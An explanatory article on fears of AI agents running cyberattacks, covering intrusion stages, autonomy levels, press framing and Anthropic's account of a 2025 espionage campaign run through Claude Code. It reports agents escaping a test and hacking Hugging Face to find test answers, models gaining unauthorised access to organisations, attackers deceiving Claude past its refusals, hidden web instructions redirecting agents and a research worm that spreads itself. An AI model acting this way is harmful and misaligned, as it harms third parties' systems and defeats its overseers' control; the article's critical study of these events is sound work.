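# Fears of autonomous AI agents conducting cyberattacks

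## What an autonomous cyberattack is and what people fear

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. It is autonomous to the extent that software, rather than a person, decides what to do next during the attack. Since late 2025, AI companies, security firms and governments have warned that AI agents can now make many of those decisions. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for most of the work in an espionage campaign. But people use "autonomous" to describe very different arrangements, and the warnings cover several fears, each of which needs different evidence to support it.

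### The stages of an intrusion

In a hypothetical attack, somebody wants a small museum's list of donors. The museum sells tickets through its website, does its accounts on an office computer and keeps the list on a file server.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, gathering information for later use, such as what software the museum's website runs, who works there, and which machines can be reached from outside its network. The attacker finds that the ticketing software has a known vulnerability, a flaw that allows misuse. The software's maker published a fix in the spring, but the museum never installed it. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. The attacker gets into the web server with an exploit, the code or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. This stage is called "initial access" in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods maintained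 by the American non-profit MITRE, and is shortened to "entry" here.

The web server doesn't hold the donor list, so the attacker has to move from the first machine entered to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. This often takes an intruder through several systems and accounts, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and an intruder who uses legitimate passwords and the network's own tools may be harder to notice. At the museum, the attacker goes from the web server to the accounts computer and then to the file server. The attacker then copies the list out of the network, which is called exfiltration. A different attacker might instead do damage by wiping the files, or by scrambling them and demanding payment, which is called ransomware.

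Few intrusions move in such a straight line. If the password found on the accounts computer does not open the file server, the attacker goes back to reconnaissance, this time from inside the network, and tries something else. Much of an intruder's skill goes into this backtracking, which is the part older attack software handled worst.

### What an AI agent adds

A language model on its own only produces text, such as an explanation of a flaw or a draft of some code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes a plan, picks a tool, carries out the action and evaluates the result before deciding on the next step. An agent that fails to get into a locked file server can therefore look for another way in.

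The agent framework is the software around the model. It supplies tools and memory, and splits a large job into tasks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a coordinating agent may pass subtasks to specialised agents that share a memory, so that they can work on several parts of a job at once.

What an AI agent can do depends on both its model and the framework around it. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that a framework's maker partly loses control of it, because anyone can later put in a stronger model. They cite a network-testing research tool whose developers reported a 16- to 25-fold improvement with the models released around November 2025. A framework that supplies missing technical facts at the right moment can also get results from a small model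 that looked harmless in earlier tests. Testing a model alone may therefore reveal little about what it can do inside a good framework.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's is more useful for discussing attacks because it excludes much ordinary automation. A conventional vulnerability scanner also works without supervision, as Mayoral-Vilches (2025) notes in *Cybersecurity AI*, but it crawls a site and flags whatever matches known patterns. An agent can judge which parts of the site look promising and write an exploit for them.

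### Attacks without an operator are old

Cyberattacks have been able to spread without anyone at the keyboard for nearly forty years. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began to copy itself across the internet. It was a worm, which Spafford defines in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* as a program that runs independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. By the estimates he gives, it reached 3,000 to 6,000 computers, or 5 to 10 per cent of the roughly 60,000 then connected.

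The Morris worm read files on each machine to find others nearby, tried more than one flaw and guessed passwords from word lists. But its author had fixed all of these methods in advance, which made it possible to stop the worm. Less than twelve hours after its discovery, researchers at Berkeley had interim measures to halt it, and by the next evening they had posted repairs for every flaw it used.

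NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more harm. The U.S. Department of Justice accused Russian military intelligence officers of deploying it (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). The attackers hid it in updates to a Ukrainian tax program. According to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), they then only had to let it spread. It combined an exploit for a Windows flaw with a tool that collected passwords, so it also reached machines whose owners had installed the fix. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, it paralysed 17 of 76 ports, and staff had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It also reached hospitals in Pennsylvania and even Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. A White House assessment put the total damage at $10 billion.

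Attacks that run by themselves and attacks that go beyond what their makers intended, both of which people now fear from AI, have therefore already happened without it. An attack with no operator is weak evidence of something new. The new element would be a program that works out its next step from what it finds, including steps its author never wrote down.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a program and released it in a sealed network of 33 machines. It used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run where its maker can't monitor it. Over fifteen seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to about 20 machines on average. It also exploited three flaws published after the model's training had ended, by reading public notices about them. The researchers had planted common flaws in the network, which made it an easy target,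 and they gave the worm no means of hiding. Still, repairing the fixed set of flaws it used was enough to stop the Morris worm in 1988, while an agent might try other routes after one flaw is repaired.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy. Mayoral-Vilches adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars and rates security tools from 0 to 5 by how much work they can do alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The four labels below do not come from any published scale. They describe what people did in a particular attack, because that is what an investigator can hope to establish. The same agent may fall under any of them.

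| Degree | Division of work | At the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted attack | People carry out the attack; a model advises or writes code. | The thief asks a chatbot about the ticketing flaw, then enters every command by hand. |
| Supervised attack | An agent carries out most steps; people approve the important ones. | The agent gets into the web server, proposes moving to the accounts computer and waits for a yes. |
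| Delegated attack | A person sets the target or goal; an agent does the rest. | The thief names the museum, asks for the donor list and goes to bed. |
| Undirected attack | An agent breaks into a system that no person meant it to attack. | A tourist board asks an agent for local visitor figures. The museum's are private, and the agent breaks in to get them. |

The line between supervised and delegated attacks is the hardest to draw because it depends on what counts as a human decision. Mayoral-Vilches takes the strict view that anyone who can veto the result at any point is part of the system. He applies this view to XBOW, a commercial security-testing product whose makers called it fully autonomous, although their staff reviewed its findings before sending them out. The agent's share of the work doesn't determine the category. If an agent carried out nine-tenths of the steps at the museum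 but the thief approved the move to the file server, the attack was supervised.

Some cases involve both delegated and undirected attacks. If the thief's agent goes on from the museum to the firm that handles the museum's payroll, the attack on the museum is delegated and the attack on the firm is undirected. Other attacks only look undirected. Happe and colleagues describe web pages with hidden instructions for visiting agents to attack another site. The agent's owner didn't intend the attack, but whoever planted the instructions did, so it is a delegated attack that uses someone else's agent.

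None of the four labels measures skill. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, and the same distinction applies to attacks. A delegated attack can be much less skilled than an assisted one.

### Four separate fears

The most ordinary fear is that people who already know how to break into networks will do it faster and in more places. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that a single operator could run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, and NCSC New Zealand's guidance *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns of attackers using newly found flaws at greater speed and scale than before. This would require little autonomy, since it would be enough for AI assistance to cut the time an attack takes from a week to an afternoon.

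Good evidence for this fear would show a group with a known history entering more networks, or finishing sooner, without adding people. The comparison with the group's past is essential, since a long list of attempted targets may show only that attempts now take less effort. The evidence would count against the fear if attempts multiplied while successful entries stayed level, or if operators spent the hours they saved on correcting their agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists agents' typical failures as irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of an operation and failing to recover from simple errors, and a person has to deal with each of these.

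A second worry is that AI will let people carry out attacks they could not have mounted before. Happe and colleagues argue that the skill needed to use or develop offensive tools has dropped sharply. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more state and non-state actors the means to break into networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* raises the possibility of large-scale attacks by less sophisticated criminal groups.

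It is harder to show that agents let unskilled people carry out attacks than to show that agents make attacks faster, because investigators seldom know how skilled an attacker was beforehand. The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which novices attempt the same intrusion with and without an agent. Without such a trial, a real attacker's notes or mistakes might show that they did not understand what the agent was doing. The comparison also has to account for what novices could already do, since Metasploit, a widely available toolkit, gave unskilled people ready-made exploits long before language models. If novices with agents got no further than novices with Metasploit, or if the supposed beginners turned out to be experienced, the case for this fear would be much weaker. A campaign by a capable state group is weak evidence about what novices can do. Csernatoni and Pawlak concede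 this about the 2025 espionage case, though they expect the barriers to fall over time.

People also fear that AI will attack when nobody has asked it to. In August 2026 the NCSC warned of "unintended or unsanctioned activity" by agents, with risks that increase as autonomy grows, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). An OpenAI agent under test has already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To classify such an incident, an investigator needs the agent's instructions as well as a log of its actions. The incident would not belong in this category if an outsider had given the agent a hidden command, or if a user had asked for the break-in and later denied it. It would still belong if a test had told the agent to attack but failed to mark where the exercise ended, though it would then be evidence more of poorly defined limits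 than of an agent acting on its own.

A stronger version of the fear is that an agent becomes a lasting threat that nobody controls. Csernatoni and Pawlak list what a persistent attacker would need besides hacking skill: infrastructure, computing power and money, coordination between copies, and ways to avoid detection and shutdown. Evidence for this version would have to show an agent obtaining and keeping these for itself, which a single unauthorised break-in does not show. An agent that stops when its task ends, or when its owner closes the account, is evidence against it.

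The last fear is that if agents attack and other agents defend, the exchange may be over before any person has understood it. Csernatoni and Pawlak say that cybersecurity developed around human adversaries and intrusions measured in hours and days. The NotPetya malware was already faster, crippling Maersk's offices and ports within minutes, while staff needed about two hours to disconnect the company's global network. Evidence that agents make this worse would include records of when an alarm was raised, when somebody could have acted on it, and when the harm was complete. It would also include cases in which defenders, to keep up, let software act without approval and the software shut down something it should have left running.

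Some losses have more to do with slow human decisions made long before an attack than with the attack's speed. Before Maersk was attacked, its IT executives had flagged outdated systems and a network with too few internal barriers. The company planned and budgeted a redesign but never carried it out, because the improvements did not count towards the executives' pay. Speed is also a poor explanation for the loss when an intruder gets in through a flaw that has had a fix for months, or when an alarm sounds in good time and nobody looks at it.

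## How the press, companies and officials have described the threat

In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into an American military computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break in like that. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications, which warned of foreign states, terrorists and criminals.

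The film WarGames shows two dangers: a boy who breaks into a military computer, and the computer itself, which keeps trying to launch missiles after he stops playing because it is still pursuing the goal of the game. Reagan's directive on computer security covered people who break in, but not a machine that won't stop. Much public discussion of AI agents treats the two dangers as one, and some of it still draws on films. The fear of break-ins was justified even though the film's plot was invented, because Reagan's officials found a real weakness when they checked. Public statements about a threat are good evidence of what people believe and may act on, but much weaker evidence of what attackers can do.

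Claims of firsts also predate AI agents. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas and billed it as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament, a claim that was true only with the qualifiers "all-machine" and "tournament". Seven programs found flaws in software, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies, with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, won its makers $2 million, then competed in the contest for human teams at the DEF CON hacker convention and came last. The programs used no language models and ran on a simplified operating system built for the event.

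### A run of firsts

Four more claims of this kind drew attention between November 2025 and July 2026. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which reports on attackers from the company's own observations, made the first. About a week later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had found on Claude. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) contained the third, and the journalist Forlini (2026) made the fourth in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

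| Date | The claimed first | The qualification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google: malware that uses a language model while it runs | Google called this "still nascent". |
| November 2025 | Anthropic: a "large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention" | It is the first "documented" case, and people chose the targets. |
| May 2026 | Google: an attacker with a zero-day exploit developed with AI | Google "believe[s]" that AI developed it, and may have stopped the attacker from using it. |
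| July 2026 | Forlini: the "first significant autonomous AI hack" | Everything depends on "significant"; the agents came from a company's own test. |

Taken literally, Anthropic's sentence is odd, because the Morris worm and NotPetya, both well documented, had already spread widely with no operator. The sentence leaves out the new element, which was that a model made decisions along the way. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, is clearer. It describes the AI finding and exploiting flaws "in targets selected by human operators", then continuing through lateral movement to exfiltration.

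News outlets varied in how faithfully they reported Anthropic's qualifications. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'*, put the company's wording in quotation marks in the headline. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* omitted "large-scale" and "substantial" from the headline, though the article quoted the whole sentence. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* attributed to Anthropic "the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack", but later gave the company's figure of 80 to 90 per cent for the share that Claude had automated. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent matters because it may contain the decisions that separate a supervised attack from a delegated one.

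In May, Google said its analysts had found a script for getting past the second login check in a popular administration tool. The script worked only for someone who already had a valid password. The analysts inferred with "high confidence" that a model had helped to write it, because the code was full of textbook explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The inference was reasonable, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) presented it as "the first confirmed case of its kind". The article added that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with the exploit's use.

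Security companies, like journalists, sometimes stretch the word "autonomous". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an "autonomous hacking campaign" by a Chinese-speaking attacker. An agent searched for targets and began attacks by itself, but Unit 42 attributed the confirmed impact to manual exploitation.

### Google's "era of autonomous attacks"

On 16 November 2026 Google published two accounts of its research into a tool that its researchers had found on an attacker's server. The tool turned newly published software fixes into exploits and tested them without anyone approving each step. In the shorter account, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), Google also invites readers to see how its AI Threat Defense product uses its Gemini models against such attacks. The longer account is the November issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*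 (2026), subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, gave a more careful description of the finding than the slogan. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), she called it "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to get in. Her description does not cover what happened after entry. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) extended the claim to an attack with no human involved "at any stage of the intrusion", although the sentence it quotes from Google covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but their presence does not show that an agent decided when to run them.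 If Axios's claim from a year earlier was correct, this was also not the first fully automated attack.

Other headlines on the same research varied widely in how specific they were. Riley's (2026) *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* was the most informative because it identified the step that the attackers had automated. Arghire's (2026) *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* was nearly as specific. Kidwai's (2026) *Google Issues Ominous Warning* used the word "ominous" to convey alarm.

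*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports a useful qualification from John Hultquist, the chief analyst of the group that did the research. He said attackers mostly don't use groundbreaking methods but go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". This is true of the tool on which Google based its slogan. The tool learned about flaws from their fixes, so each flaw it found this way already had a fix. It would have got into the museum through the ticketing software because the museum never installed the fix from the spring. Because the tool works faster, it might also have got into a more careful museum that took a week to install the fix. The finding therefore supports the fear of faster attacks by people who already know how to attack, but it is much weaker evidence that agents can do things nobody could do before.

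The word "era" also implies many cases, and Vanderlee was describing a first example. Google had evidence beyond one server, having seen other agent frameworks used against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia. But it didn't disclose how many organisations the tool had successfully attacked, as Matthews noted, and it said that some of the AI-written exploits failed and that such tools often left recognisable traces. Google's findings, even if all correct, don't show whether autonomous attacks are common.

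Google's language had grown more dramatic over the year. Its November 2025 report had the plain subtitle *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools*. The September 2026 issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was titled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and on 30 October its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) announced "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The stronger language isn't necessarily exaggeration, because the findings had changed too, from malware that requests code from a model to a tool that starts from a published fix and attempts a break-in. But the word "era" had lost some of its force by then. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) had already used it for malware that Google itself called nascent, and Axios had declared an "age" the same month.

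### Skynet and the Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, people online compared them to Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, an article for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) asked computer scientists about the comparison. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said the agents' behaviour was in essence no different from a chess program beating him at chess: "it's just a program pursuing its objectives." Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon said that agents can go "rogue" for various reasons, but that sentience is not one of them. One reason he gave is that developers train models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations,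 such as not hacking into systems. His colleague Vincent Conitzer was less definite about whether AI has a mind and wanted more research into how AI and human cognition compare. He explained the behaviour by saying that developers train some agents to be very persistent, then sometimes give them impossible tasks, and the agents look for ways to cheat.

The researchers rejected the idea that agents share Skynet's motive, but they did not claim that agents are safe. Russell's chess program is harmless because it can only move pieces on a board, while an agent with internet access can act on other people's computers. Russell said that agents are becoming more capable of pursuing their objectives and so cause more harm. Conitzer expected "a lot more things" to be hacked, some of them with serious results. The article also mentions an independent journalist, Aaron Parnas, who had raised the possibility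 of agents in American military systems launching nuclear strikes on their own, a scenario similar to the plot of *WarGames*. The experts shared Parnas's concern about attacks on institutions, but their more immediate worries were about halted services, personal computers and money.

Reporters found it hard to describe the threat without treating the models as if they had minds. Forlini called Hugging Face's 23-page account a "stapled sci-fi novel". She writes that the models slipped out of their "shackles" and went on "a mini hacking spree", then adds in a subheading that the AI did not know it was hacking. Both descriptions treat the models as characters, first as escaped prisoners and then as innocents. Hugging Face avoids this in its conclusion, which she quotes, arguing that agents let an intruder try far more routes and replace a dead end sooner, while leaving defenders more traces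 to make sense of.

Several commentators also objected to "rogue" because it takes attention away from the people in charge. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The AI scientist Yann LeCun compared the affair to removing the mechanisms that stop an autopilot from crashing, telling it to fly into the ground at all costs, and then reporting a crash. In *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026), a security expert argues that companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks. This objection concerns blame and leaves the technical question open, since an agent can do something nobody wanted even when somebody is responsible for it.

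A more serious version of the Skynet comparison is about agents that nobody can switch off. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a disagreement over this risk. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, said that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that the chance of one running loose was zero, because Anthropic's most capable models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist essentially only in data centres. This is a strong objection for those models, but it doesn't cover smaller ones, such as the open-weight model used by the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

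Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of agents might within six to twelve months create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. Without these details, which are close to the requirements that Csernatoni and Pawlak set out for a persistent attacker, the forecast is hard to check.

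### The recurring frames

Apart from rogue AI, which evokes the fear of attacks nobody asked for, three images recur. The first is a war or an arms race. SecurityWeek described a "full-blown war" in which attackers build AI systems, companies add AI defences, and those defences give attackers more to target. The Next Web put "cybersecurity arms race" in the web address of its story on the May zero-day. This image evokes the fear of agents fighting each other faster than anyone can follow. It also suggests that the answer is more weapons, although Hultquist attributes much of the trouble to fixes that nobody has installed.

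"Machine speed" is vaguer, because it covers two fears. It may mean that a known group finishes its work sooner, or that the attack is over before a person can respond. ITPro's *'We can assume that all threat actors are using AI'* reports a case in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, which is long enough for someone to notice and act. Vanderlee spoke of agents achieving objectives "in seconds and minutes", which would often be too fast for a person. Martin (2026) made fun of the phrase in a spoof newsletter, *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, by putting "MACHINE SPEED ATTACKS" in capitals over a link that leads nowhere.

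The third image is a threshold, though speakers mean different things by it. Google used it in November for a delegated attack, in which criminals hand the work of exploitation to AI. *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, a TechRadar opinion piece from August 2026, applied the phrase "cybersecurity's most feared threshold" to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had no attacker behind it. Anthropic had called its 2025 discovery an inflection point, and Vanderlee used the same term a year later. The image of a threshold also makes a gradual change sound like a single event, although autonomy can rise at one stage of an intrusion and stay low at the next. DeBolt (2026) proposes a better question in *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*: where does AI give attackers enough leverage to change an intrusion's cost, speed or scale?

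The fear that AI will let unskilled people carry out cyberattacks gets fewer headlines than the fear of rogue machines and has no comparable image. It usually appears as a remark about the "low barrier to entry", as the November report put it. Gizmodo warned against thinking that the new threats come only from "mindless, reward-hacking bots", since human hackers have found the tools very useful.

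*The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) provides the closest analysis of such language. Lawson, who has studied doom-laden talk in the American cybersecurity debate, examined an October 2026 article by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies. One tactic he found was conflation, which presents several different threats as one large one. Marcus's list of related news included agents accessing bank accounts, cyberattacks in Japan and deepfakes. Fortune's label for the same month, "Black October", similarly covers both a decade-old software flaw and agents "going off script".

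Lawson's best example of another tactic, appropriation, is the coverage of a cyberattack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. Marcus wrote that agents "may have" facilitated the attack, and linked to a page that did not mention agents. The Associated Press said it was unclear whether AI was involved, then quoted an academic who thought an AI laboratory's experiment might be to blame. Experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Each "may" is defensible by itself, but readers still come away connecting AI agents with the attack.

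Lawson examined one article in detail, which he chose because it contained so many of the tactics. No one appears to have studied the coverage systematically, by taking a representative sample of articles and recording how much autonomy each headline claims and whether the source supports it. The headlines discussed here show that qualifications get lost, and at which points, but they can't show how often this happens.

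### Who is speaking

Martin's newsletter takes its title from FUD, "fear, uncertainty and doubt", the security industry's derogatory term for marketing that frightens people into buying things. The commercial interests are seldom hidden. Google's threat reports carry a link for requesting a demonstration. Richard Werner, who wrote the TechRadar piece about the feared threshold, is a consultant at Trend Micro, which sells security software. DeBolt is president of the threat-intelligence company Intel 471, and his article is sponsored content. A commercial interest does not always produce the most dramatic account. DeBolt argues against the obsession with full autonomy, although the question he prefers is one that threat-intelligence companies are paid to answer.

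Officials and politicians also have interests that can affect how they describe the threat. Senator Chris Murphy responded to Anthropic's 2025 announcement by writing that this "is going to destroy us" unless AI regulation became a national priority "tomorrow". Axios reported the announcement alongside CISA's loss of more than a third of its workforce that year and cuts to state and local governments' security budgets. An agency in that position has a strong reason to stress the danger. It may also be right that it needs the staff, and its motive doesn't show whether it is.

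The sceptics' commercial ties also deserve scrutiny. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments", is a vice president at SentinelOne, a security company. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official who now works for Merlin Group, said that companies could manage harmful AI behaviour by monitoring agents and restricting their permissions. Businesses that sell established security controls benefit from the view that those controls can handle the problem. That view may well be correct, and so may Google's view that defenders need more automation.

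The best reply to the charge that AI companies raise alarm out of self-interest is that they have also published facts that hurt them. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed autonomous hacks by their own systems. Anthropic admitted that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In response to OpenAI's admission, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and fifteen attorneys general in all wrote to demand that it preserve its records. Companies are unlikely to make such damaging admissions as marketing, so one can be fairly confident that the incidents happened.

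The confessions are weaker evidence of how or why it happened. OpenAI named itself on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and its next update, seven bullet points long, did not say when it had first realised that its models were responsible. It later published an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but Martin complained that nobody with cybersecurity expertise had contributed to it. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach made the same criticism in *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA* (2026), under a headline about storytelling that had "lost touch with reality". Even an embarrassing admission can make the product look good. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models were now so capable "in so many dimensions" that one could lose track of how capable they were in any single one.

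## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. It traced the activity to a group it called GTG-1002, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it catches abusing AI.) Two months later Anthropic announced the campaign as the first documented case of its kind.

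The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), there were as many as four, and the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims but told the newspaper that the group had not got into the US government.

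Nearly everything outsiders know about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which could examine the attackers' requests to Claude and Claude's responses. It had no comparable view of the victims' machines or of any work the group did with other software.

The attackers mostly used open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. They built their own agent framework, which split each intrusion into small jobs, gave the jobs to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building this framework was the hardest part of the operation, and that people had done it.

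### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets, with almost no input from Claude, and entered them into the framework. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so they got it to cooperate by deceiving it about who they were and what the work was for.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude searched several targets' systems at a time for weak points. It worked largely by itself, then returned its findings to a person. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not go on to the next step "until the human reviews".

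In the third phase, Claude looked for a way into the target's network. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a flaw, researched it, wrote an exploit, tested it and reported the results. Claude used the exploit to enter the network only after an operator had read the report and approved the attack, but it had tested the exploit before that approval.

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. Anthropic describes the human role in this fourth phase in two slightly different ways. In one passage, people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move between systems. In another, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", which would have left Claude free to enter many ordinary systems without asking.

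Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example of this phase, Claude also created an account on the victim's system through which the attackers could return, and downloaded data from it. An operator reviewed the findings and approved what the group would finally take only after Claude had taken these steps.

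The sixth phase was documentation, which Claude produced throughout the campaign. It recorded what it had found, stolen and tried, so that the work could resume after a break or pass to another operator. Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not by itself have removed any such teams from the victims' networks.

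Over ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts as its investigators identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Congress under oath in December 2025 that an automated system had raised the alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). When Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, asked why it had taken that long, Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from and split the work into pieces that looked harmless individually.

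### Testing the 80 to 90 per cent figure

The best-known number from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the company has described it as a share of different things. In the full report it is a share of "tactical work", which excludes strategic decisions such as the choice of targets. In Anthropic's shorter summary it is a share of "the campaign". Graham told Congress in writing that it was a share of the campaign's tasks, and in person that it was a share of the work "that previously required humans to do". These shares can differ a great deal. If an agent does 85 of a campaign's 100 tasks, it has done 85 per cent of the tasks, even if the other 15 took most of the skill.

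Anthropic did not publish the count behind its estimate. It cited the campaign's tempo, volume of requests and patterns of activity as evidence. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to have made them by hand or approved each one. (Anthropic's summary originally had "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.) The speed is weaker evidence that Claude was making the decisions, because an ordinary network scanner can also send several requests a second. Anthropic also reported that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

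Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. Ten people out of eleven is 91 per cent, close to the top of the range. The two estimates are not independent, since both come from the same company and Graham used one to illustrate the other.

The two examples in the full report allow a rough check, because Anthropic gives the time that Claude and the operators spent on each.

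| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 2 of 242 minutes (0.8%) | 10 of 70 minutes (14.3%) |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 5 of 365 minutes (1.4%) | 20 of 140 minutes (14.3%) |

People accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time. The lowest share combines the shortest human time with the longest time for Claude, and the highest does the reverse. If longer jobs also had longer reviews, the range narrows to about 3 to 5 per cent. Measured by working time, Claude's share was at least as high as Anthropic claimed.

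Time is a poor measure of autonomy, though. If Claude had finished the one-hour job in half an hour and the operator had still taken ten minutes to review it, the human share of the time would have risen from 14 to 25 per cent, even though the person had done no more work. The two examples also leave out the weeks or months people may have spent building the framework and any time they lost on false leads.

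The decisions people made in those few minutes matter more than the time they spent. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points", where people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final exfiltration. Graham testified that the attack could not progress without those approvals, so it was a supervised attack. Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security similarly called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the title of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

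The attack could arguably be called delegated instead. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers worked "literally with the click of a button, and then with minimal human interaction". If their approvals were a formality, they were not really supervising. But in the same interview, Klein gave examples of what the operators told Claude, including "Don't continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?", which show them doing more than pressing a button. Anthropic has not published how often the operators stopped Claude or questioned its results, which would be the best evidence of whether the attack was delegated.

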